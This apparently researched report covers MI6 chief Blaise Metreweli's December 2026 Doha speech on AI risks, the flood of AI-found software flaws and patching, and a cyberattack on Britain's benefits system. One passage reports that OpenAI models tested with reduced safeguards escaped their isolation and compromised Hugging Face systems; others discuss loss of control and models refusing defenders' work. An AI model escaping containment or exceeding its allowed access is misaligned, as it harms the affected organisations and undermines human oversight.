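# MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli's warning about AI at the Doha Forum, December 2026

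## What Metreweli said in Doha

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Qatar that artificial intelligence (AI) brings "potentially catastrophic risks" and that the world should expect a period of cyber disruption. She asked AI developers to let independent testers examine their most advanced models before release. She also said that Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines for AI despite their differences. These hotlines are permanent direct lines between governments for use when an incident might escalate.

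In the week before the speech, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's state benefits, was "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline when Metreweli spoke. According to the Associated Press's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), the AI industry and the US National Security Agency had also warned that AI could undermine the digital defences of banks, governments and national infrastructure.

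Metreweli heads the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), better known as MI6. Its officers gather secret information abroad, largely by recruiting agents, people with access to secrets who choose to share them. Two other British bodies are relevant to what she said: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on cyber defence and helps handle major attacks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

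The Doha Forum is an annual policy conference in the Qatari capital. At the 2025 meeting, Qatar's prime minister said it brings together decision-makers, thought leaders and experts (*Remark of HE Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman bin Jassim Al Thani*). The 2026 meeting was the 24th, and its theme was global trust. Metreweli's speech was partly about talking to adversaries, which suited the setting because Qatar has made mediation a large part of its foreign policy.

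### The speaker

Metreweli, a career intelligence officer, studied anthropology at Cambridge, joined MI6 in 1999 and spent most of her career in operational posts in the Middle East and Europe, with a spell as a director at MI5, the domestic security service (Heuclin, 2025, *Britain appoints first female MI6 head, who calls herself a ‘self-confessed geek’*). Immediately before becoming chief, she was director general for technology and innovation, a post the service calls "Q". She is the 18th chief and the first woman in the role. The chief is known inside government as "C", reports to the foreign secretary, and is the only member of MI6 whom the government names in public.

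Press reports disagree about when Metreweli started. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced her appointment on 15 June 2025, and she was to take over from Richard Moore that autumn. Some later reports treat the date of the announcement as her start date. Agence France-Presse (AFP), for example, wrote in Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) that she became head of MI6 in June 2025. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, given at MI6's London headquarters, she spoke of her "first few weeks" in the post, which fits an autumn start.

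That was her first public speech as chief, and Doha was only the second. MI6 chiefs rarely speak in public because nearly everything they know comes from people whose lives depend on secrecy. In the 2025 speech, Metreweli said she was speaking because the service needs the British public's trust, and she thought it could keep that trust only by showing people what it is and what it stands for. She added that this openness does not extend to revealing secrets. The same limit applied in Doha, where she could describe dangers and say that her service was following them, but could not explain how it knew about them.

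### War first

The British government published the text online that same day under the title *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, with a note that it was a transcript of the speech exactly as delivered. Metreweli spoke about war and trust for some 800 words before she turned to Ukraine, and she did not use the term "AI" in that opening section.

She saw "three interconnected forces in play: conflict, tech and trust". On conflict, she counted more than 65 wars and disputes involving states in the previous year and said that the overlaps between them made each harder to settle. She pointed to North Korean and African troops in Russia, and to the Iran-backed groups that had spread fighting across Lebanon and Yemen. On technology, she said that exponential change could do great good but was speeding up and enlarging every threat. She also worried that people who feel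 they must keep pace with machines that never stop may withdraw, and that countries may wall off their own technology just when they depend on one another most. She said that conflict and technology both weaken trust, because conflict breeds suspicion and technology makes it easier to deceive people.

From this she described 2027 as a time of "unpeace". She argued that war, though terrible, is easy to recognise, that governments have military doctrine to guide them in it, and that negotiation can end it. Sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war have no such rules. A government targeted by them may not know when to respond or how strongly, which raises the chance of misreading an opponent. If cheap and increasingly autonomous tools are added, she said, "we may face unprecedented danger". The headline of Lin's (2026) Fortune article *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with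 China* set that phrase beside the hotlines, as though the danger were AI itself. In the speech, the phrase concludes an argument about escalation between states, a danger that autonomous tools make worse.

The summary of Wintour's (2026) Guardian article, *The UK’s intelligence chief warns of the ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*, also reports Metreweli as saying that the use of AI brings the front line "ever closer to home". In the transcript, she says that war has brought the front line closer, through drones, sabotage and assassination plots as well as cyber operations. She also listed cognitive warfare, the term for hostile efforts to change what people in another country believe, trust or decide. AI plays some part in several of these, but an assassination plot does not require AI, and she did not claim that it did.

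Metreweli gave more figures on Ukraine than on any other subject in the speech. She put Russian casualties at more than 1.6 million, including over 600,000 dead, with about 50,000 more killed or wounded every month. Russia had taken only 0.3% of Ukraine's territory during the year, she said. She listed problems inside Russia, including fuel shortages and a drained sovereign wealth fund, and judged that more attrition was most likely. She said that Russia, frustrated at the front, had turned to attacking Ukrainian civilians and frightening off Ukraine's supporters. When she visited Kyiv a few weeks earlier, water and electricity were cut off.

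*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives the fullest press account of this part of the speech. Metreweli said to expect more cognitive warfare as Russia increased its misinformation budget and used AI for personalised manipulation at scale. Her example was a story from that week about a telephone call between Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, which she called "completely fake". Russia has repeatedly denied waging hybrid warfare of this sort. Metreweli also said that Britain had no wish to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and that major conflict was not inevitable.

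Metreweli said that only a diplomatic settlement could end Iran's conflict with the United States, but that the regime's hold on the Strait of Hormuz and its rearmament could restart the war. She offered Tehran a line from the Persian poet Rumi about meeting in a field, and Euronews' *UK spy chief warns of AI risks and calls for collective action* (2026) led with the quotation.

Reuters said "much" of the speech was about AI, which seems fair, since Metreweli's requests to developers, her appeal to China and her plans for Britain's year at the head of the G20 all concern AI. But she spoke at length about war before raising any of these, and she returned to it when she urged people to be ready for "escalation and confrontation". AI interested her mainly as something that makes existing conflicts faster and harder to understand.

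### "The promise and the peril"

Metreweli said her service had started using AI early, partly to detect threats and partly to learn about the technology itself. It now works with American partners, industry and the AI laboratories, according to *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release* (Constantin, 2026). "We're with the labs, we are alive to the algorithms," she told the forum. She said this gave the service an unusual view of "both the promise and the peril".

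That claim is large but vague. She didn't name a company, and being "with" a laboratory could mean anything from regular meetings to early access to unreleased models, which would justify very different degrees of confidence in what she said next.

She began by saying that defenders had been racing in recent weeks to patch vulnerabilities discovered by AI before anyone could exploit them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and a patch is the update that repairs it. She then predicted "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and advised states, businesses and individuals to follow their national cyber security guidance, which in Britain comes from the NCSC.

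Metreweli blamed nobody in particular in her line about disruption, but the Telegraph, as quoted in Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026), presented her message as a call to brace for more AI attacks from Russia. She did accuse Russia of cyberattacks in Europe and of using AI to manipulate people. The flaws that AI is finding are a wider problem, though, because any attacker who learns of one can use it, whether they work for a government or a criminal gang.

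Most of the headlines came from Metreweli's next sentence, in which she said MI6 and its partners were tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks, where AI might accelerate access" to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. She included in the same list attacks on critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure. She hedged the warning by calling the risks "emerging" and "potentially catastrophic" and by saying that AI "might" accelerate access. Associated Press left "potentially" out of its headline but included it in its opening sentence.

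A more consequential change came in the body of the same report, where Associated Press wrote that "rogue actors" might use AI to develop the weapons. The direct quotations in The Straits Times and Al-Monitor do not contain that phrase and present only AI itself as the danger. The phrase probably came from a different part of the speech. Associated Press also reported her saying that AI was "being used and abused", whether by states or rogue actors, and The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia* (2026) rendered the same remark as "states and malicious actors". The claim about rogue actors and the weapons then spread to Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools and added that "such actors" would attack infrastructure and cryptography as well.

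The difference matters for policy because her actual wording could also cover states that use AI to build their own weapons, and those are the same states she wanted to negotiate with. If rogue actors were the whole problem, governments would all be on the same side, and the remedy would be to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals.

The other discrepancies are small. Reuters reported her saying that cryptography underpins "our society", while Associated Press and The Next Web, the site that carried Constantin's article, both used "economy" in their paraphrases. Reuters quotes "access to the development of" weapons. AFP quotes "access to or the development of", which is slightly wider because it also covers obtaining a finished weapon. Reuters published its report almost two hours before the official transcript went online, which may explain some of the differences.

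Metreweli's last warning was that people might lose control of AI. Unlike her concern about weapons, which was about what people might do with AI, this danger need not involve a hostile government or terrorist. She said that MI6 was watching "unprecedented leaps" in what AI can do, and she called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that in turn helps build the next generation, "imminent". Governments and companies therefore needed mechanisms, she said, to stop AI's capabilities from growing beyond human ability to oversee or control them.

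Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was also giving AI special attention. He had opened an AI threat centre at the agency in October 2026, as Constantin noted.

### Three requests to developers

Metreweli made three requests of developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", which Lin set out most clearly. She asked that independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, that developers put defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and that a human stay at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy.

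The models she wanted tested are frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-release testing means checking such a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. Testing should come before release because "released models cannot be recalled," she said. "It is a one-way door."

Taken literally, this is true only of some models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can alter it, restrict it or switch it off after release. The developer permanently loses that control with an open-weight model, because it publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves) and anyone can download, run and alter the model. If researchers later find a dangerous ability in such a model, the developer can issue a safer version, but as Lin pointed out, people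 who have the earlier one can go on using it. A hosted model can still do harm before its developer notices, so there is a case for testing both kinds early, but for open-weight models this may be the only chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model.

The second request received the least attention. Associated Press left it out and condensed the other two into calls to open laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in key decisions. But of the three, it follows most directly from her remarks about patching, because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to whoever has it first, and a developer can decide who that will be.

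The accounts differ on the third request in a way that would affect anyone trying to comply. Lin's version puts a human at the decision point, which suggests that a person must approve the action before it happens. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports the request as being that people, not software, should answer for high-stakes decisions. This version concerns responsibility, so a company could satisfy it by naming a manager to take the blame for whatever an autonomous system did.

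All of this was voluntary, as Metreweli has no power over AI companies and did not ask for any. She cited Burnham and King Charles III, who had gathered industry executives that week to present principles for responsible AI development. She said both recognised that regulation would lag behind the technology, and so developers should act without waiting for laws to compel them. She called for an "adaptive moral framework". She also implied that AISI, the government's testing body, is underfunded. By her figure, it receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or about $40 in every $1 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of that spending goes on chips and data centres that a testing institute would never need to buy, but it gives a sense of how small AISI is next to the industry it examines.

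### China and the G20

Metreweli told the forum that China still posed a challenge to Britain's security, but she argued for cooperation on AI. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, so no country could make the technology safe alone. She described Chinese laboratories as being at the cutting edge of open-weight development and said the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in how the world manages the risks. The two sides, she said, "can, and we must, talk to each other" about it.

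Metreweli thought the two countries could agree on hotlines and incident reporting (a set procedure for telling others about an AI accident, misuse or near miss), on testing and evaluation, and on a shared understanding that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". Headlines focused on the hotlines. Europeans TODAY ended its quotation after incident reporting, which makes the offer look like a purely diplomatic arrangement for emergencies. The full list also covers how companies in both countries develop AI, which would be much harder to negotiate.

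She announced no agreement or timetable. Her words "can agree" described a possibility, and nothing she said in public shows that anyone had raised the idea with Beijing. There was a precedent in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and China were among the countries that backed a declaration calling for international cooperation on AI safety, but that declaration did not set up a hotline.

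Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of leading industrial and developing nations, in 2027. Metreweli said Britain would use the year to seek a global agreement to build what she called "AI for Good".

### What had changed in a year

Much of what Metreweli said in Doha was already in her December 2025 speech, which also had human agency as its theme. In that speech she described a space "between peace and war", said that conflict was not inevitable, and spoke of both the promise and the peril of technology.

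AI was a minor part of the speech. Metreweli mentioned it four times, once in reference to her own university studies. She listed it with biotechnology and quantum computing among the advances that were changing war, and gave the example of AI-powered robots and drones, which are good for factories and devastating on the battlefield. She also presented AI as an opportunity for MI6, whose officers were to become as fluent in the programming language Python as in foreign languages. She remarked in passing that discoveries that cure disease can also create new weapons. She did not mention AI that improves itself or escapes control, and she made no requests of developers.

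Metreweli said in 2025 that control over powerful technologies was moving from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals. In Doha a year later, she spoke directly to those corporations.

The change on China is sharper. In her 2025 speech, Metreweli discussed China in a single sentence, saying that it would be central to the century's transformation and that MI6 had to keep informing the government about its rise and what that meant for British security. In Doha, she also presented China as a government to talk to about AI, a subject on which she thought it had something to contribute. The two positions are compatible, since MI6 has long kept up contacts with hostile states and she had promised in 2025 to go on engaging "directly, and with respect" with those working against Britain. But publicly naming AI as a subject for such talks was new.

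### How much of it can an outsider check?

Much of what Metreweli said about AI was already public. Burnham had spoken about the attack on the benefits system on the Monday, the companies and the National Security Agency had issued their warning about digital defences, and the fake call had circulated in the press. The fear of AI that builds its own successors had also been voiced within the industry. Lin reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shared Metreweli's worry that AI could improve its next generation faster than people could learn to control it.

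Other statements rest on her word. She gave no source for her figures on Russian losses and no figure for the increase in Russia's misinformation budget. On chemical and biological weapons, she said only that MI6 was tracking a risk. An agency would do that whether it had caught someone using AI to make a pathogen or had only read AI developers' safety reports, so outsiders can infer very little from her statement. She may well have known more, but she described no case, so the speech is not evidence that one exists.

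Metreweli predicted broad cyber disruption, more cognitive warfare and imminent recursive self-improvement, but she gave no date or probability for any of them. The last prediction is the boldest, and nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing whether "imminent" meant months or years, and how much of the work AI must do for it to count as recursive self-improvement.

By contrast, public records make it possible to examine whether AI has changed the pace of the race to patch. Software makers publish their fixes, usually with a date and often with a note on who found the flaw and how.

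## Software flaws found by AI and the race to patch them

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on a day the industry calls Patch Tuesday. Before June 2026 it fixed about 100 flaws in a typical month. In *There's only so much code*, a post for Cisco's Talos threat research unit, Dontje (2026) counted 975 flaws fixed in September and 1,415 in October.

Metreweli's remark about the race to patch is easy to confirm from numbers like these. Her forecast of broad disruption is harder to assess, because so many fixes could also mean that software is becoming safer. Disruption follows if attackers exploit flaws before the fixes are installed, or if hurried patching breaks things, and by December there was some evidence of both.

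### From discovery to attack

Most flaws are mistakes that a programmer made long ago and nobody noticed. A well-meaning researcher who finds one, with or without AI, reports it privately to the software's maker, so that attackers don't learn of it before there is a defence. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch, checks that the patch doesn't break anything else, and then publishes it. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Most yearly totals of flaws in the press are counts of CVE entries.

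A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. A browser may need only a restart, but a bank or a hospital often has to test the patch with its other software and then schedule a time to take the system offline. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes and target machines that don't have it yet. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers find first and use before any patch exists. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that many machines still have.

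AI can help people find flaws, write fixes and build attacks faster, because these are all work on code. It helps much less with installing patches, as when a hospital has to choose a night to restart its systems. If researchers report twice as many flaws, the public is safer only once software makers have written twice as many patches and users have installed them. Until users install them, attackers can also use the extra patches to find more weaknesses to try.

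An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose 1,000 machines need a patch and their owners install it at a steady daily rate. Each day that one machine stays unpatched after an attack appears counts as one "machine-day" of exposure.

| Days until every machine has the patch | Day the attack appears | Machines still open that day | Total exposure (machine-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
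| 50 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 800 | 16,000 |
| 25 | 10 | 600 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, most machines are patched before an attack appears. If AI lets attackers be ready on day 10 instead of day 40, exposure rises sixteenfold, even though owners patch as fast as before. Doubling their speed undoes much of the harm, but they would have to finish in under 16 days to get back to 1,000 machine-days.

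The number of patches is a separate problem. An IT team that can install 10 patches a week but receives 20 will be 100 behind after ten weeks. If it installs them in order, a patch that arrives then will wait ten weeks, even if attackers have not become faster.

### What AI has found

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". This is an informed judgement, because CVE entries need not record which tool found a flaw. The timing is consistent with his view, since Microsoft's numbers jumped in June, two months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual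 ability to find flaws.

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to that model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*, the programme found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws with the model's help and called it "every bit as capable" as world-class human researchers.

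Yet VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The two figures may be compatible. A company that searches its own code with the model does not have to credit Anthropic, one CVE entry can cover several flaws, and some flaws may still be waiting for a fix. But outsiders cannot check most of the "thousands" from public records. If Bressers is right about AI's share, most of the flood comes from the many other researchers and companies now using AI tools to search code, and would continue even if Anthropic closed its programme.

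A CVE total counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also examines severity. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year, to 10,740 in August. High-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only about 3% of the total. Researchers were reporting fewer low-risk flaws and more that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mostly finding trivial flaws.

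### Are attackers keeping pace?

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that researchers publish. They had already exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. In *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, which gives a slightly lower count for October, Kovacs (2026) identified the exploited October flaw as a way around a Windows security feature.

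Estimates of how quickly exploitation is growing vary widely. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up 71% from 10.5 a month in 2025. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that were exploited was steady at about 1.4%, but because the total doubled, that means twice as many exploited flaws.

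In Google's figures, zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. If the monthly totals include zero-days, there was a larger rise in the other flaws, which attackers began to use only after disclosure, from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Faster patching can prevent attacks on those flaws. The numbers are small, and a few busy months could distort them.

Faster patching cannot prevent every attack, because even an owner who installs each patch on the day it comes out may be too late. VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI. In nearly a third of cases, attackers were already striking on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024.

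An exploited flaw may not do much damage either. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The mood changed the next month, which commentators named "Black October" after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and GitLab, a service companies use to store and build their code.

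Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and he conceded that "fine" would undersell this to anyone who had not been expecting turbulence. He thought the chaos had so far fallen mainly on people who run large digital products. (He was writing a month before Burnham disclosed the attack on Britain's benefits system.)

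Lambert also gave an example of why a flaw does not necessarily lead to disaster. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Such a site would be dangerous in criminal hands, but a criminal would still have to bring victims to it and find a way to profit from their files. Counts of flaws, and even of working attacks, leave out those later steps.

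### Patching is the slow part

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads fixes automatically and the user only has to restart it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* still found a median gap of 19 days between a fix and the release that delivered it to Firefox users. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix during that gap. Mozilla has been shrinking the gap by moving minor releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

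Businesses typically take many weeks or months to repair a flaw, which puts them in the table's 50-day rows or worse. More staff can help, but they cost money. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. It also collects 25 names that people had coined for the flood of flaws.

In the week before Hendrix and Faler published their article on 18 November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. They read the outages as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking systems. That is plausible, though the outages alone do not establish what caused each one. If they are right, defenders were already causing part of the disruption Metreweli predicted before she gave her speech.

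One remedy is to patch the riskiest flaws first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to rank flaws by evidence of exploitation, by how exposed the affected machine is and by how much its failure would harm the business, because a severity score alone is a poor guide. For example, a team that knew which flaws were already under attack on release day could have started with 4 of Microsoft's 2,390 patches in September and October. But no team can know which flaws will be attacked in the following weeks, and attackers can pick one that a team has put at the bottom of its list.

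### Giving defenders the first look

Several developers already use staged access to put defenders first, as Metreweli asked. The developer keeps a new model on its own servers and at first gives access only to a chosen group, whose members search their software for flaws and fix what they find. The developer gives the public access later, usually after adding safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. By May 2026, software vendors had received access to both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ahead of the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

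The practice has spread to China. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Beijing company Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws through practice. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, ahead of the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

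Giving early access to the makers of widely used software makes sense, since one fix at Microsoft protects more people than a fix at a small firm. But it leaves out most of the people who have to defend computer systems. A local council or a volunteer who maintains a small open-source package can't use the model early and has to wait for other people's patches. The volunteer may also receive many new flaw reports and no help with fixing them.

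A frontier model may refuse to help even defenders who have ordinary access to it. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictions on these models hamper security teams responding to an attack, while their opponents face no such limits. A developer cannot easily solve this by dropping the restrictions, because a request to examine malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from the criminal who wrote the code. The developer therefore has to check who is asking, which takes time that a team under attack does not have.

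Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, proposes giving nearly everyone access to the best hosted models and monitoring for abuse. He argues that attackers are unlikely to depend on a service whose staff can monitor and block them, and that they can instead use open-weight models, which are only months behind and have safeguards anyone can remove. On this view, withholding a hosted model hinders defenders much more than attackers. The proposal's weak point is the monitoring, which has to catch attackers before they get something useful from the model.

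How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, which AISI has tried to measure. It gives models tasks that each test a specific cyber skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks containing flaws, in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack without help. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the likely leaders among open-weight models when they were released. It found that they trailed the best closed models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

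A network that AISI has built to contain flaws is an easier target than a well-run bank, so these results show the gap between models better than they show what either kind could do to a real victim. The gap matters more for staged access, and later events are consistent with a short one. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos alarming, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's trained parameters about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Mozilla could fix its browser and release the update in five months, but many large organisations would still be installing patches by then. The programmer jyn's blog post *a year to fix security*, which urges the industry to use the time left, describes deployment as the hard part that remains.

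OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands and to deal with old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in the first recommendation, though hardly in the second. The same document acknowledged that while OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their cyber abilities, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

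### Will defence win in the end?

The optimistic case starts with the finite number of mistakes in old code. Talos expects the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through that code. Software makers can then run the same tools on new products before selling them, so attackers will be searching code that no longer has the easy flaws. Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the systems under attack. He also points out that attackers have had AI tools for tricking people for several years, but have not transformed their operations.

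Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably increase. An attacker's AI can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often cannot tell when they have succeeded, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A human therefore has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it. The NCSC is building an automated defence system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon described making such systems safe to act alone as an unsolved problem.

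The advantages Saxe describes apply mainly to companies that write software and have the resources to examine it, while the difficulties Chismon describes mostly affect organisations that run software other people wrote. Saxe and Chismon can both be right, with the first group recovering years before the second. A similar split may explain two opposite forecasts from November that Hendrix and Faler recorded. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. Within a week, according to a newspaper report, Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Linux has some of the most closely examined code in the world and thousands of people to repair it. A water company may depend on a control system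 whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago, so flaws would be a problem for it even if the supply of them did not grow.

The argument that AI will favour defenders in the long run therefore seems sound for software that someone still maintains. But how bad the transition will be depends on how fast organisations can install patches and how much old equipment they can replace.

### What the NCSC tells people to do

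The guidance that Metreweli told people to follow includes the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), which is the most relevant to the flood of patches. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, published it on 1 May. He warned that skilled people using AI can now quickly exploit "technical debt" on a large scale. This debt is the backlog of problems that organisations build up when they choose short-term gains over building resilient products. He said the result would be a "forced correction", a wave of patches across almost all kinds of software.

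The NCSC wants organisations to start with whatever attackers can reach from the internet, then move to internal infrastructure and critical security systems, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale*. To install patches faster, organisations should turn on automatic updates, including on embedded devices (the small computers inside other equipment), according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026). Where a product offers it securely, they should also use "hot patching", which applies a fix without a restart. The article adds that they should update by default, so that staff need a reason to delay a patch.

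Updating by default shortens exposure by days but risks an occasional bad patch. That risk is probably worth taking for a household or a small firm with nobody to test patches. The November outages suggest that an airport or a bank should first try each patch on a few machines, which requires enough staff to finish testing in days rather than weeks.

Some systems will never get a patch, so their owners have to replace them or put them beyond an attacker's reach. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, highlighted the NCSC's warning that "patching alone may not be sufficient" for old products. In autumn 2026 the NCSC added three pieces of guidance on recovering from disruptive attacks, preparing for them and making them less likely, as Whitehouse (2026) noted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* in early October. Chismon advised organisations to start using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising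 threat reports for human analysts, and to judge more ambitious uses partly by how far their effects would spread and whether staff could reverse them. He told organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

All this costs money that many British organisations have put off spending. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that such attacks could exploit, and called for urgent investment.

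## The attack on Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spends more than any other British government department. On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, it detected suspicious activity in its systems and took several online services offline. The outage is well documented, but the government has published no evidence for Burnham's statement that the attack was AI-enabled.

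### Six days without Universal Credit online

Reports differ on the date of the shutdown. ThreatRoundup's *UK’s Benefits Department Pulls Online Services After Cyber Incident* (2026) put it on Friday 27 November, as did the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, put it on Thursday. The department published its first notice (DWP, 2026) at 8.11 on Friday morning, when the services were already down. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) dated the detection to Thursday night, so the shutdown came within hours of it, probably still on 26 November, which would make Friday the first full day without the services.

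Unlike the other accounts, Faisal (2026) reports in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* that the department noticed the activity on Wednesday evening and acted on Thursday. This may be a mistake, since "the previous evening" would be correct if counted from Friday's notice.

The shutdown covered Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), the state pension, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not open their online journals, where they report changes and exchange messages with staff. Nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or PIP online. Bereaved families also could not use Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to several departments at once, according to *UK's Benefits System Goes Dark After 'Serious' Cyber Incident* (Faisal, 2026).

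Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, and they could not do that online either. They had to go to a jobcentre or give the figures to a case manager by phone, the minister Lilian Greenwood said in a written answer on 7 December (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

The department kept making about 2.5 million payments a day and said that regular payments were unaffected. Some claimants reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), but it is not clear how many did or whether the attack was the cause. People who had just lost a job were worse off than existing claimants because they had no regular payment to continue. The department promised to backdate claims where appropriate, but backdated money would arrive too late to pay that week's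 rent.

Bureau of AI reported that the department moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines. *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, by the technology site KBY Technologies, gave The Register's figure of 1,400. The figures may differ because the department added people as the outage went on.

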